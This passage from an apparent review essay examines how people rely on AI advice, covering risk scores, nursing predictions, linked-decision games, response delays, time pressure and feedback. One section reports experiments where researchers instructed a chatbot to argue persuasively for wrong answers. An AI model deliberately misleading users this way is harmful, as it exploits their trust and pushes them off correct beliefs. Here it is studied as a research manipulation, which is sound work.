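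Lee and colleagues also cite other field studies of decisions that were at least as serious, and some found larger effects. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. However, the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomized trial by Imai and colleagues (2023), giving judges a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

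### Nurses who followed bad predictions

A study of nursing seems to point the other way. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The original paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 under the title *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, as TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports. (TDAI is a data-analytics institute at Ohio State University, where the three researchers work.)

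Participants each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Good ratings were high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predicted chance of an emergency as a percentage, notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

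Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. Some of the misleading predictions concerned routine cases that participants handled easily on their own. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the notes did not support it. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the notes had.

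Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If participants could not tell the predictions apart, *d* was low, and raising the stakes alone would not have helped much. But the researchers did not vary the stakes, so this is a conjecture.

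### Why the professional results differ

It would be wrong to conclude that serious consequences make admissions officers independent and nurses dependent. The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect reliance:

| | College admissions | Intensive-care cases |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Working admissions officers | 450 students and 12 licensed nurses |
| Consequences | Real applicants got in or did not | None for the patients, whose cases were in the past |
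| What the AI provided | A rough score to help officers direct their attention | A prediction of the very thing participants had to judge |
| What the researchers varied | Which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score | Whether participants had AI support, and how accurate it was for the case |
| What they measured | Admission or rejection | A concern rating on a scale of about ten points |

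The nursing study has a serious subject, but its participants could not harm anyone, and most were still in training. On the four variables at the start of this section, their situation was closer to an online participant's than to a ward nurse's. Their ratings show how misleading predictions can affect clinical judgment, but not how often a nurse responsible for a patient would accept such predictions.

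The advice also differed in quality, since the admissions experiment compared two reasonable scores and the nursing study included predictions that were badly wrong. The admissions experiment therefore did not test whether an officer who ignores a difference of one or two points might still follow a wildly mistaken score. The nursing measure was also more sensitive. A nurse who becomes slightly more worried can move her rating by one point, while an officer who becomes slightly more favorable toward an applicant will usually still reject him.

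To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers have to change one of the four variables while keeping the people, the task and the advice the same. The maze and dot experiments varied payment this way and got different results. The admissions experiment involved professional accountability and possible harm to applicants, but both were present for every application, so it can't show the effect of either.

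Even if higher stakes always made people check more, their reliance on AI could rise or fall. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check always reveals whether an answer is correct. One person used to accept every answer without checking, and another used to ignore the AI. If higher stakes lead both to check every answer, each will follow the AI 80% of the time. The first person's reliance will have fallen from 100% and the second's will have risen from zero, but both will make better decisions.

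## Decisions that depend on earlier decisions

The loss from a wrong answer also depends on how it affects later decisions. Someone who gets one maze wrong loses only that maze's bonus, because the mazes are repeated decisions, separate problems in which one answer does not alter the next problem. A shopkeeper who follows bad advice about this week's order begins next week with less money and a full storeroom. The shopkeeper's orders are linked decisions, in which each choice changes the situation or the options at the next step.

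Researchers use "sequential" both for decisions that depend on earlier ones and for series of unrelated decisions, so there seems to be more evidence on linked decisions than there is. For example, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use the word for a set-up in which people answer 30 unrelated questions. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, observe that most research on algorithm aversion examines one-off decisions, where the main question is whether people follow a recommendation.

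### What a linked problem consists of

Researchers often describe a linked problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. It has four parts:

- states, which describe the situation at each step, such as the shopkeeper's stock and cash
- actions, which are the choices open to her, such as how much to order
- transitions, which determine how her action and chance events, such as the number of customers, produce the next state
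- a payoff, which may arrive in parts along the way or only at the end

In repeated decisions, the transitions don't depend on the action, since the next question is the same whatever she answers.

Because of the transitions, it may be impossible to judge one piece of advice by itself. Suppose an AI advises the shopkeeper to double her order this week and to advertise next week. Her profit depends on both choices:

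| | Advertises | Does not advertise |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the order | $500 | $100 |
| Keeps the usual order | $200 | $300 |

The AI's plan is the best one, but following half of it is worse than ignoring it. In the earlier example with independent errors, by contrast, moving halfway to the AI's forecast was much better than ignoring it.

Whether she should double the order also depends on what she will do later. If she gets the advertising done with probability *p*, doubling the order earns 100 + 400*p* dollars on average, while her usual plan earns a sure $300. She should therefore reject the AI's first recommendation if *p* is below one half, even though the AI is right about the best plan.

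### Five answers that must all be right

Linked decisions can also change how carefully a person should check an AI whose accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI gives five answers and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Checking an answer catches half of the errors, which raises its accuracy to 95%. All five answers are right with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if she accepts them unchecked, and 0.95⁵ = 0.77 if she checks them all. What the checks are worth depends on how the answers combine:

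| Payment | Average earnings without checks | Average earnings with five checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for each right answer | $4.50 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
| $5 only if all five are right | $2.95 | $3.87 | $0.92 |
| $5 if at least one is right | $5.00 | $5.00 | Less than $0.01 |

If each check takes 10 cents' worth of her time, as in the previous section, five checks take 50 cents' worth. She should then check every answer when all five have to be right and accept every answer under the other two payment rules.

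The difference comes from *L*, the loss from an error, in the previous section's formula for the value of a check, *q* × *d* × *L*. The chance of an error, *q*, is 0.1 and the share of errors a check catches, *d*, is 0.5. When each answer earns a dollar, *L* is $1 and a check is worth 5 cents. When all five have to be right, an error costs her $5, but only if the other four answers are right. If she leaves those four unchecked, the average loss is 0.9⁴ × $5 = $3.28 and the check is worth about 16 cents. If she checks them, it is worth about 20 cents, so each check makes the others more valuable.

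The right amount of checking can change from step to step. Suppose she learns after each step whether the answer was right. Checking the fifth answer is worth 25 cents if the first four were right, but nothing if any of them was wrong, because the $5 is already lost. A researcher who sees her accept the fifth answer unchecked can't tell whether she is overrelying without knowing whether the first four were right.

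The example assumes that the AI's errors are independent. If the AI instead makes all its mistakes together, because it misunderstood the task at the start, all five answers are right 90% of the time. One check that exposes the misunderstanding could then be as useful as five separate checks.

### What people carry from one problem to the next

Even in repeated decisions, a person's experience with one problem can affect how she treats the AI on the next. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this effect directly. On each of 30 questions, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Sixty laypeople answered school science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms.

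People who had just reported more trust in the AI were more likely to switch to its answer when they disagreed with it on the next question. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80–0.95 between trust and switching. They grouped all decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. The groups also mix different people, so the pattern may partly come from trusting people who switch often throughout, and need not mean that the same person switches more when her trust rises.

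The researchers then used the ratings to decide when to intervene. In one experiment, the AI gave reasons for its answer only when a participant's trust was below 5. This reduced underreliance in low-trust moments by 13–31% compared with a group that never saw reasons. Giving reasons for doubt when trust was above 8 reduced overreliance in high-trust moments by 10–23%, and a forced ten-second pause also helped. Showing either kind of explanation on every question worked less well. The researchers randomly assigned people to these conditions, but an explanation can change a person's trust and therefore which of her later decisions count as low-trust. The low-trust moments they compared were therefore not random.

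### One bad day at the lemonade stand

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tracked participants' reliance through a larger failure. Their 449 participants ran a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days. Each morning they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, they saw an advisor's recommendation after making their own choice and could switch to it.

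At first, the advice was perfect, and the share of participants who took it rose from 60% on day 3 to 85.5% on day 7. On day 7, the advisor recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, only 61% took the advice. By day 10, the share had recovered only to 66%, although the advice was accurate again.

The failure cost participants who followed the advice about 10 US cents. Many of them would have lost nearly as much without the advisor, because the weather forecast was sunny that day and customers bought eight to ten cups on sunny days. Rejecting the advisor afterwards looks like underreliance, given its record until then. Every participant experienced the failure, so there is no comparison group, but the sudden drop in the share taking the advice, after several days of growth, is hard to explain otherwise. The drop was smaller when the advice came with more information. The share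 fell by 41% among participants who got no explanation of the algorithm's advice, by 21% among those who read that it was 90% certain, and by 16% among those who read which data it used.

On day 11, participants got the option to let the advisor decide without seeing its recommendation. The share who used the advice in either form jumped to 94%. Ben David and colleagues suggest that people were glad to hand over the responsibility and the effort, perhaps because the stakes were low.

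Each day in the business game is a separate problem, because the weather on one day doesn't affect the next and unsold cups disappear overnight. If unsold cups carried over, a participant who had followed the advice on day 7 would start day 8 with ten cups, while one who had made only two would start with two. If demand on day 8 were nine cups, the first participant should make none and the second should make seven, so the advisor's usual recommendation to make as many cups as people will buy would be wrong for both.

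### Relying on a weak algorithm

People can also keep relying on an algorithm that makes their forecasts worse. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) had 288 students at Osaka University forecast share prices 30 days ahead from charts of the previous year. The researchers told some students that their algorithm had an average error of 4.9%, and others that theirs had one of 18.4%. In four of the six groups, students first practiced on ten charts and then saw their own results, either alone or alongside the algorithm's. Their own average error on the practice charts was about 8%.

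The main tasks gave no feedback. In one of them, participants could change their forecast freely after seeing the algorithm's, and the average weight of advice was:

| Practice beforehand | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Saw own results | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Saw own and the algorithm's results | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, people gave the two algorithms about the same weight, although they had read how accurate each one was. An error of 18.4% is hard to interpret for someone who doesn't know how large her own errors are. Practice helped people give less weight to the bad algorithm, but it also made them less likely to use the good one in another task where they had to choose between its forecast and their own.

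In both tasks, people with the bad algorithm ended up with less accurate forecasts than they had started with. This is a little surprising for the groups that had practiced, because the average weight they gave the algorithm was almost exactly the best one if their errors and the algorithm's were independent. For a person with errors of 8% and an algorithm with errors of 18.4%, that weight is about 0.16. But people may have reached that average by copying the algorithm on some charts and ignoring it on the rest, which is less accurate than giving it the same weight on every chart. The errors may also have been correlated, which would make the best weight lower. Tse and colleagues conclude that, at least in some domains, excessive reliance is as much a concern as algorithm aversion.

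### Streaks of success and failure

A person who watches an AI might react to how often it is right or to the order of its successes and failures. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) separated these effects in an experiment with 900 participants, and analyzed 810 of them. Each participant saw 24 unrelated sequences of eight successes and failures and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers attributed the same sequences to an AI predicting share prices, a human predicting them, or dice rolls.

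The researchers measured the effect of the success rate by comparing sequences with their opposites, in which successes and failures are swapped. People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a mostly successful sequence than after its opposite. The difference was 61 points for human forecasters and 30 points for dice. A direct comparison found no significant difference in the size of this effect between AI and humans, though a regression on the individual decisions found a slightly stronger reaction to humans.

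Reversing the sequences so that the successes came late instead of early made almost no difference on average for AI or human forecasters. With dice, however, people were about 14 points less likely to count on a success when the recent rolls had been successful, as if a failure had become more likely.

The lemonade experiment seems to show much more sensitivity to the latest result. However, its participants experienced one large failure that cost them money, while Herold and colleagues showed all eight outcomes at once, without saying how large any error was. The day 7 failure also lowered the advisor's overall success rate, so we can't tell from the lemonade data whether people reacted to the failure's timing, its size or the advisor's worse record.

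All four experiments show how experience with an AI or information about its record can change people's reliance on it, but none shows what people do when following the AI also changes the next problem they face.

### A kitchen that loses its chef

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, studied linked decisions with a game set in a restaurant kitchen. Players assign tasks to virtual workers, aiming to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. They differ in speed, and players find out how fast a worker is at a task only by assigning it. A worker who starts a slow task is unavailable for several steps, so a bad early assignment can delay everything that follows.

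In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and then four rounds without the chef. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups for these last rounds. One group got no tip, and the others got one of these:

- "Server should cook twice", which an algorithm chose because it would improve players' results most
- "Server should cook once", which earlier players recommended most often
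- "Sous-chef should plate twice", which came from a simpler algorithm that looked for actions common in perfect games

A server who cooks two burgers leaves the sous-chef free to do other tasks at the same time. The first tip initially seems wrong because, as one player noted, the server took 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8. Players had also just learned, while they still had the chef, not to let the server cook.

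People with this tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, close to the minimum of 34 and significantly faster than each of the other groups. Players without a tip needed all four rounds to do as well as those with this tip did in the first. In an easier version with 1,317 people, where the chef stayed, people also finished significantly faster with the algorithm's tip than with the alternatives.

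Lee and Sinchaisri report that 24–48% of players, depending on the round, followed the best tip, which was to let the server cook twice, while 83–88% followed the tip to let the server cook once. The game did not show players where a tip came from, so a dislike of algorithms can't explain the difference. These rates also include players who would have done the same without a tip, so they resemble the agreement fraction more than the switch fraction.

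Of those who got the algorithm's tip, 19% achieved a perfect result in the last round, compared with less than 1% in every other group. This comparison is skewed toward the algorithm's tip, because a perfect result requires the server to cook twice, and anyone who followed the tip to let the server cook once needed at least 35 steps. Average finishing time is a fairer measure, and the group with the algorithm's tip did better on that too.

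The tip about plating made players slower than those who got no tip. It described something that perfect players do, but mostly near the end of the game, when little can still change. When decisions are linked, how often a person does what the best player would do is a poor measure of how well she is doing, because one early disagreement may hurt her result more than ten late ones.

### Finding the decision that did the damage

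Bastani and colleagues deal with this by giving each action a value that includes its consequences:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*′) is what the player can expect to earn from the next state onward if she plays perfectly. The loss from an action is *V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the amount by which it lowers the best result she can still expect. The average losses from all a player's actions add up to exactly the gap between her expected result and the best possible one.

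In the kitchen, for instance, a player might finish in 38 steps when 34 were possible. Her third assignment might have raised the fastest possible finish from 34 to 37 steps, and her seventh from 37 to 38. If the AI had advised against the third assignment, her underreliance on that one decision added three of the four extra steps, even if she followed the AI everywhere else.

This solves a problem that makes it hard to learn from linked decisions. Bastani and colleagues cite research on doctors who save time by ordering laboratory tests early. Ordering early is a simple rule, but a doctor can't easily discover it from her own results, because the length of a patient's visit also depends on her other decisions and on how busy the hospital is.

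The calculation requires knowing the best way to play, so the researchers chose a game where they could compute it. Nobody can compute the best decisions for a career or a company. The value *Q*\* also assumes that the player will play perfectly afterwards, which real players often don't.

### Good advice that led to bad rounds

Lee and Sinchaisri investigated what happened to the players who got the tip to let the server cook twice. They analyzed written answers from 247 of them, along with their results in the four rounds without the chef. Four players show how differently the same advice could turn out:

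| Times the server cooked, by round | Steps taken, by round | The player's view of the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 41, 38, 38, 38 | Tried it once and decided it was bad |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 36, 36, 38, 39 | Would have gone back to cooking once |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 38, 38, 34, 34 | Ignored it, then tried it and did better |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 35, 40, 34, 34 | Found it suspicious, then correct |

The player in the first row made a reasonable inference from what she saw. She took 41 steps when she followed the advice and 38 without it. But the tip covers only one part of a strategy, and the server's second burger helps only if the player also rearranges the other tasks. She couldn't tell from a single round whether the advice was bad or she hadn't yet worked out how to use it. The player in the last row would have missed two perfect rounds by giving up after the 40-step round.

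This differs from algorithm aversion because the advice was correct but appeared to fail. A researcher who recorded only that players stopped following a tip after a bad round could easily confuse the two.

The best strategy may not make the best advice. Lee and Sinchaisri point out that a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once. If this solution is easier to find, the less ambitious tip might be more useful to someone who will play only a few rounds. The average results after four rounds still favored the algorithm's tip, but a person reorganizing a real team may get only one attempt.

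In a further study, Lee and Sinchaisri asked 60 new players before each round whether they intended to follow the tip. Intention and behavior were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was significant only in the last two rounds, at 0.29 and 0.32. Some players presumably changed their minds, but others had trouble carrying out the advice. A few of the earlier players had lost count of how often the server had cooked or wondered whether chopping counted as cooking. By the behavioral definition, someone who tries to follow a tip and fails has not relied on it, although she would need clearer instructions rather than more trust.

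Conversely, advice can influence how a person explores a problem even if she never follows it, and a count of compliance does not measure this. Among players who at first thought the tip was probably flawed, about half agreed that it had shown them ideas they would not have had otherwise.

### When people can't refuse the advice

In the largest of these experiments on linked decisions, participants could not ignore the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a forest-fire game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while fire may spread from the others to their neighbors. The score is the number of healthy tiles at the end.

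An AI rates every burning tile, and the player may choose only among those with ratings close to the best. The researchers varied how close a rating had to be. At one extreme, players could choose any burning tile, and at the other they had little choice but to take the tile the AI rated highest.

Players did best when the AI restricted them strongly but left them some choice. They then lost about 30% fewer tiles to fire than people who played without restrictions, and about 2.3% fewer than the AI did on its own. The advantage over the AI is less certain because it comes from the best of many settings the researchers tried in the same experiment.

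The result is good evidence that an AI can improve people's linked decisions, at least in this game, but it doesn't show whether they would rely on the AI appropriately if they had the choice. Players whose options the AI restricted could not overrule it when they thought it was wrong, and players without restrictions saw no advice from it. The design avoids the problem of reliance by deciding for people whether to rely on the AI, which may be sensible where an AI is much better than they are. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that one toy game is weak evidence about other tasks, and that anyone using such a system for high-stakes decisions would also have to consider safety and fairness.

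Neither the kitchen nor the forest experiment has a matching version with separate decisions, so they can't show whether linking decisions makes people rely on an AI more or less. In the kitchen, more players followed each tip as the rounds went on, but every round began with a fresh set of orders. Players could therefore learn from repeated attempts at the same linked problem, which a manager in the middle of a single long project can't do.

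### Why reliance is harder to measure

In a judge-advisor experiment, participants have to give an answer before and after advice for every decision. Completing four burgers takes 12 assignments, so a single round would require 24 answers. The interruptions might also change how people play, because a player who has to justify each assignment separately may lose sight of her overall plan. Weight of advice also doesn't apply to most of the choices, because they are between categories, such as which worker should cook.

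A more basic problem is that later first answers are no longer independent of the AI. A player who followed the AI's advice on her first assignment is now in a kitchen she might never have reached alone. Her next answer shows what she would do there, which may differ from what she would have done without the AI. If she accepts its advice at the start and then agrees with it at every later step because only one sensible option remains, a count of switches will show that she relied on it once, even though that one decision determined the whole round.

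Comparing groups raises a similar problem. Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, which allows a fair comparison of their first choices and final results, but not of their choices in between. If one group sees explanations and follows the AI more often, its members will be in different and perhaps easier situations by the fifth step. A difference in reliance at that step could come from the explanations or from the situations.

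Bastani and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their tips. They had records of people playing without advice, but a tip can lead players into situations that those records may not contain. They assumed that players given a tip would face roughly the same situations as before, and they report that the tips did not change the situations much. This assumption is plausible for one short tip in a small game, but less so for an AI that advises on every step, because small changes in the early steps can add up.

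When decisions are linked, a researcher also can't show every participant the same prepared advice. She can do this with 50 forecasts, but not with instructions for a forest fire, because after a few steps every participant has a different fire. She has to fix a rule that produces advice for any situation, like the one the AI in the forest game uses to produce its ratings. Participants who follow the advice to different degrees will then see different advice, and the AI may be more accurate in some of their situations than in others, so its record can differ between participants even if its rule never changes.

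## Delays before the answer, the action and the outcome

On Monday, a shopkeeper asks an AI how many umbrellas to order. The answer appears after 20 seconds, she places the order on Thursday, and three weeks later she knows how many she has sold. The 20 seconds between asking the AI and receiving its answer are a response delay. The three days between receiving the advice and acting on it are an action delay. The three weeks between acting and learning whether the advice was good are a feedback delay.

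Each delay could change her reliance on the AI for a different reason. She may take the 20-second wait as a sign that the AI is thinking hard. By Thursday, she may have forgotten part of the advice or seen a new weather forecast. In the three weeks before she knows the result, she may follow the AI on several more orders without realizing that its first answer was wrong.

Time pressure is a separate variable from response delay because it comes from a deadline, although a slow answer can cause it. If a nurse has 30 seconds to decide and the AI takes 20 of them, she has only 10 left to consider its advice. If she has all afternoon, the same wait hardly matters. A researcher who slows down the AI but keeps a tight deadline therefore changes both the response delay and the time pressure, and can't tell which affected the result.

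### Waiting for the answer

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied the response delay without imposing a tight deadline. Their 240 participants, all US adults who already used AI assistants, each completed three tasks with a chatbot that began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About half did creative work, such as writing a slogan, and the others gave or improved advice, such as a reply to a friend considering a career change.

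Participants rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 on a seven-point scale) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated the answers as more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19), but no more useful after 20 seconds than after 9. Their trust in the information did not differ significantly across the three delays. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% thought the AI was deliberating or processing, and about 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate or trustworthy.

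The delay had no significant effect on how many messages people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. It may have been too short to matter. People sent between five and six messages on average, so a 20-second wait added less than two minutes to a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. However, twelve people said they had adapted, for example by putting more information into each message, and seven of them were in the 20-second groups.

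None of these results measures reliance, because participants gave no answer of their own before they saw the chatbot's, and the tasks had no correct answers. Copying isn't clear evidence of reliance either, since a person may copy a paragraph to use it or to rewrite it. The experiment shows that a longer wait can make the same model's answers seem slightly better, but not that people follow them more.

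If people did follow slow answers more, whether they were right to would depend on the reason for the delay. Some AI systems offer a quick mode and a slower one that reasons at greater length, and a user may be right to give the slower answer more weight. In the experiment, however, the same model produced all the answers and the software added the delays, so the wait was unrelated to the quality of the answer. Users often can't tell whether a model is reasoning or waiting for a free server.

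A long wait could also reduce reliance by giving people time to work out their own answer. Only five participants said they had used the wait productively, for instance to plan their next question, and all five had waited 9 seconds. But an AI that works on a question for an hour gives its user time to form an opinion first, as participants do in a judge-advisor experiment.

### When time is short

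Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied deadlines instead of delays. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers that pressed them to finish each puzzle quickly. Some saw the AI's recommendation before answering, and others only after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first overrelied on it more and answered faster than those who saw it second. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this pattern among people without timers.

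In the smaller experiment, 159 people worked with and without a timer in alternating five-minute blocks. Their behavior changed when they first worked under time pressure but changed little when the timer was removed. A researcher who compares the same person with and without a deadline may therefore underestimate the deadline's effect, because the person may keep habits developed under pressure.

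Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on AI. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), cited by Swaroop and colleagues, the effect depended on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Relying more under pressure can be reasonable, because accepting a recommendation that is probably right saves time for harder puzzles.

Whether people do better with help early or late can depend on how much time they have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, during the last third, throughout, or not at all. People with 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while people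 with 30 minutes did better if they started without it.

Zhi and colleagues measured the quality of people's work, not how far they followed the chatbot. Still, their result suggests that the same late answer could help someone who has used the wait to think but be useless to someone who has run out of time. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents. This could matter if they had to act on the chatbot's advice a week later, because they would have less knowledge of their own to check it against.

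### Between the advice and the action

In a typical judge-advisor experiment, people act on advice within seconds or minutes. The experiments on response delay and time pressure did not vary the time between advice and action either. We therefore mostly have to infer how a longer delay would affect reliance from what can happen in the meantime.

Forgetting could weaken or strengthen the influence of advice, depending on what is forgotten. The shopkeeper may forget the AI's figure by Thursday and place her usual order. If she remembers the figure but forgets a caveat, such as that the AI had no sales data for this year, she may rely on the advice more than she would have on Monday. If she adopted the figure as her own opinion, she may forget that it came from an AI. It would still influence her order, but she would not know to discount it if she learned that the AI was unreliable.

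New information complicates the measurement as well as the decision. Take the earlier forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, and the AI whose errors have one of 10. Her first forecast is 30 and the AI's is 70. With independent errors, the best weight on the AI is 0.8, so she should move to 62. Before she acts, she reads a new forecast that is as accurate as the AI's and independent of both the others. The best weight on each forecast is proportional to one divided by its error variance:

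$$\frac{1}{400} : \frac{1}{100} : \frac{1}{100} = 1 : 4 : 4$$

The AI's advice now deserves a weight of 4/9, or 0.44. A researcher who applies the usual formula for the weight of advice, and doesn't know about the new forecast, would get very different results depending on its value:

| New forecast | Best final forecast | Measured weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 48 | 0.44 |
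| 70 | 66 | 0.89 |

When the new forecast happens to agree with the AI's, the formula counts all of her movement toward 70 as reliance on the AI. When it doesn't agree, a researcher who expected a weight of 0.8 would wrongly conclude that she had relied too little on the AI.

An action delay also gives people time to reconsider. The shopkeeper can look up last year's sales or call another shop, so she is more likely to catch an error. But she may also start acting on the advice in small ways, such as by clearing a shelf for the umbrellas. Changing her mind then becomes harder, and she may keep to the plan even if she has doubts.

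### An AI that is wrong every time

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that provide direct evidence about feedback, though only about whether people get any, not how long they wait for it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered each one again.

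The advisor was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. On the first four questions, a helpful chatbot always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. On the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. Jones and colleagues recorded how many people adopted its answer:

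| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback after each question | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
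| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

*Share of people who adopted the advisor's answer to the last question.*

In Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one participants felt unsure about. Those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful chatbot more often than the unhelpful one, but those who got no feedback followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right every time.

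Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last question was a harder test of the chatbot's influence, because it was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer when the chatbot had previously been helpful, compared with 21% when it had been unhelpful. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference.

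Following the chatbot was reasonable given what these people knew, even though the 67% looks like severe overreliance. They had seen it be right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had turned out to be wrong. More generally, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. The people who followed the chatbot got the answer wrong because the researchers had switched it to the wrong side.

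People without feedback were somewhat sensitive to whether the chatbot was right. When it disagreed with them on one of the first four questions in Experiment 3, 81% adopted its answer if it was true and 48% if it was false. But resisting a false answer did not make them more cautious with the same chatbot later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

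The researchers argue that people start out trusting chatbots and lose that trust through bad experiences, rather than building it through good ones. In Experiment 4, 83% of people adopted the chatbot's answer when it disagreed with them on the first question, before it had any record. Experiment 3 fits this less well, since people followed the helpful chatbot much more often with feedback than without it. A good record may matter most when an advisor contradicts something people feel sure about.

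### Hints and human advisors

The hints in Experiment 3 stated which answer was correct and gave no reasons. Overall, 17% of people followed the hint on the last question, compared with 42% who followed the chatbot after a conversation. Forecasting experiments that show only a number may therefore underestimate how often a chatbot would change people's minds.

Measured in odds, a good record seems to make people more likely to follow an advisor's hints by about as much as it does for advice given in conversation. With feedback, the odds of following a helpful advisor were roughly eight times those of following an unhelpful one in conversations and five times for hints, but Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between these effects. People may learn from an advisor's record in a similar way whether or not they can talk to it.

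In Experiment 4, some participants played the advisor and argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Over all five questions, 65% of people ended up with the human advisor's answer and 83% with the chatbot's. On the last question, a helpful record made people significantly more likely to follow the chatbot, but not significantly more likely to follow the human advisor.

This doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to a knowledgeable person. The human advisors were ordinary participants, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. The researchers also didn't tell people what kind of advisor they had, and 53% of those with a human advisor thought it was an AI. The comparison therefore reflects the quality of the arguments more than people's attitudes to AI.

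### No feedback is not late feedback

Jones and colleagues did not test whether delays make people overrely on AI, because their participants learned the correct answer either right after each question or only once the experiment was over. People whose feedback is late might behave like the group that had to wait until the end, and then adjust when their first results arrive.

People who get feedback after a delay might adjust less than people who get the same feedback immediately. Jones and colleagues point out that real results often depend on many things besides the advice. Someone who followed an AI's suggestions for a job application and was rejected two months later may not know whether the suggestions were bad, and may not remember exactly what they were.

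Participants also had less reason to be careful than many real users, because they earned nothing for right answers. A chatbot instructed to mislead people differs from one that makes unintended mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice.

### Counting the bad answers

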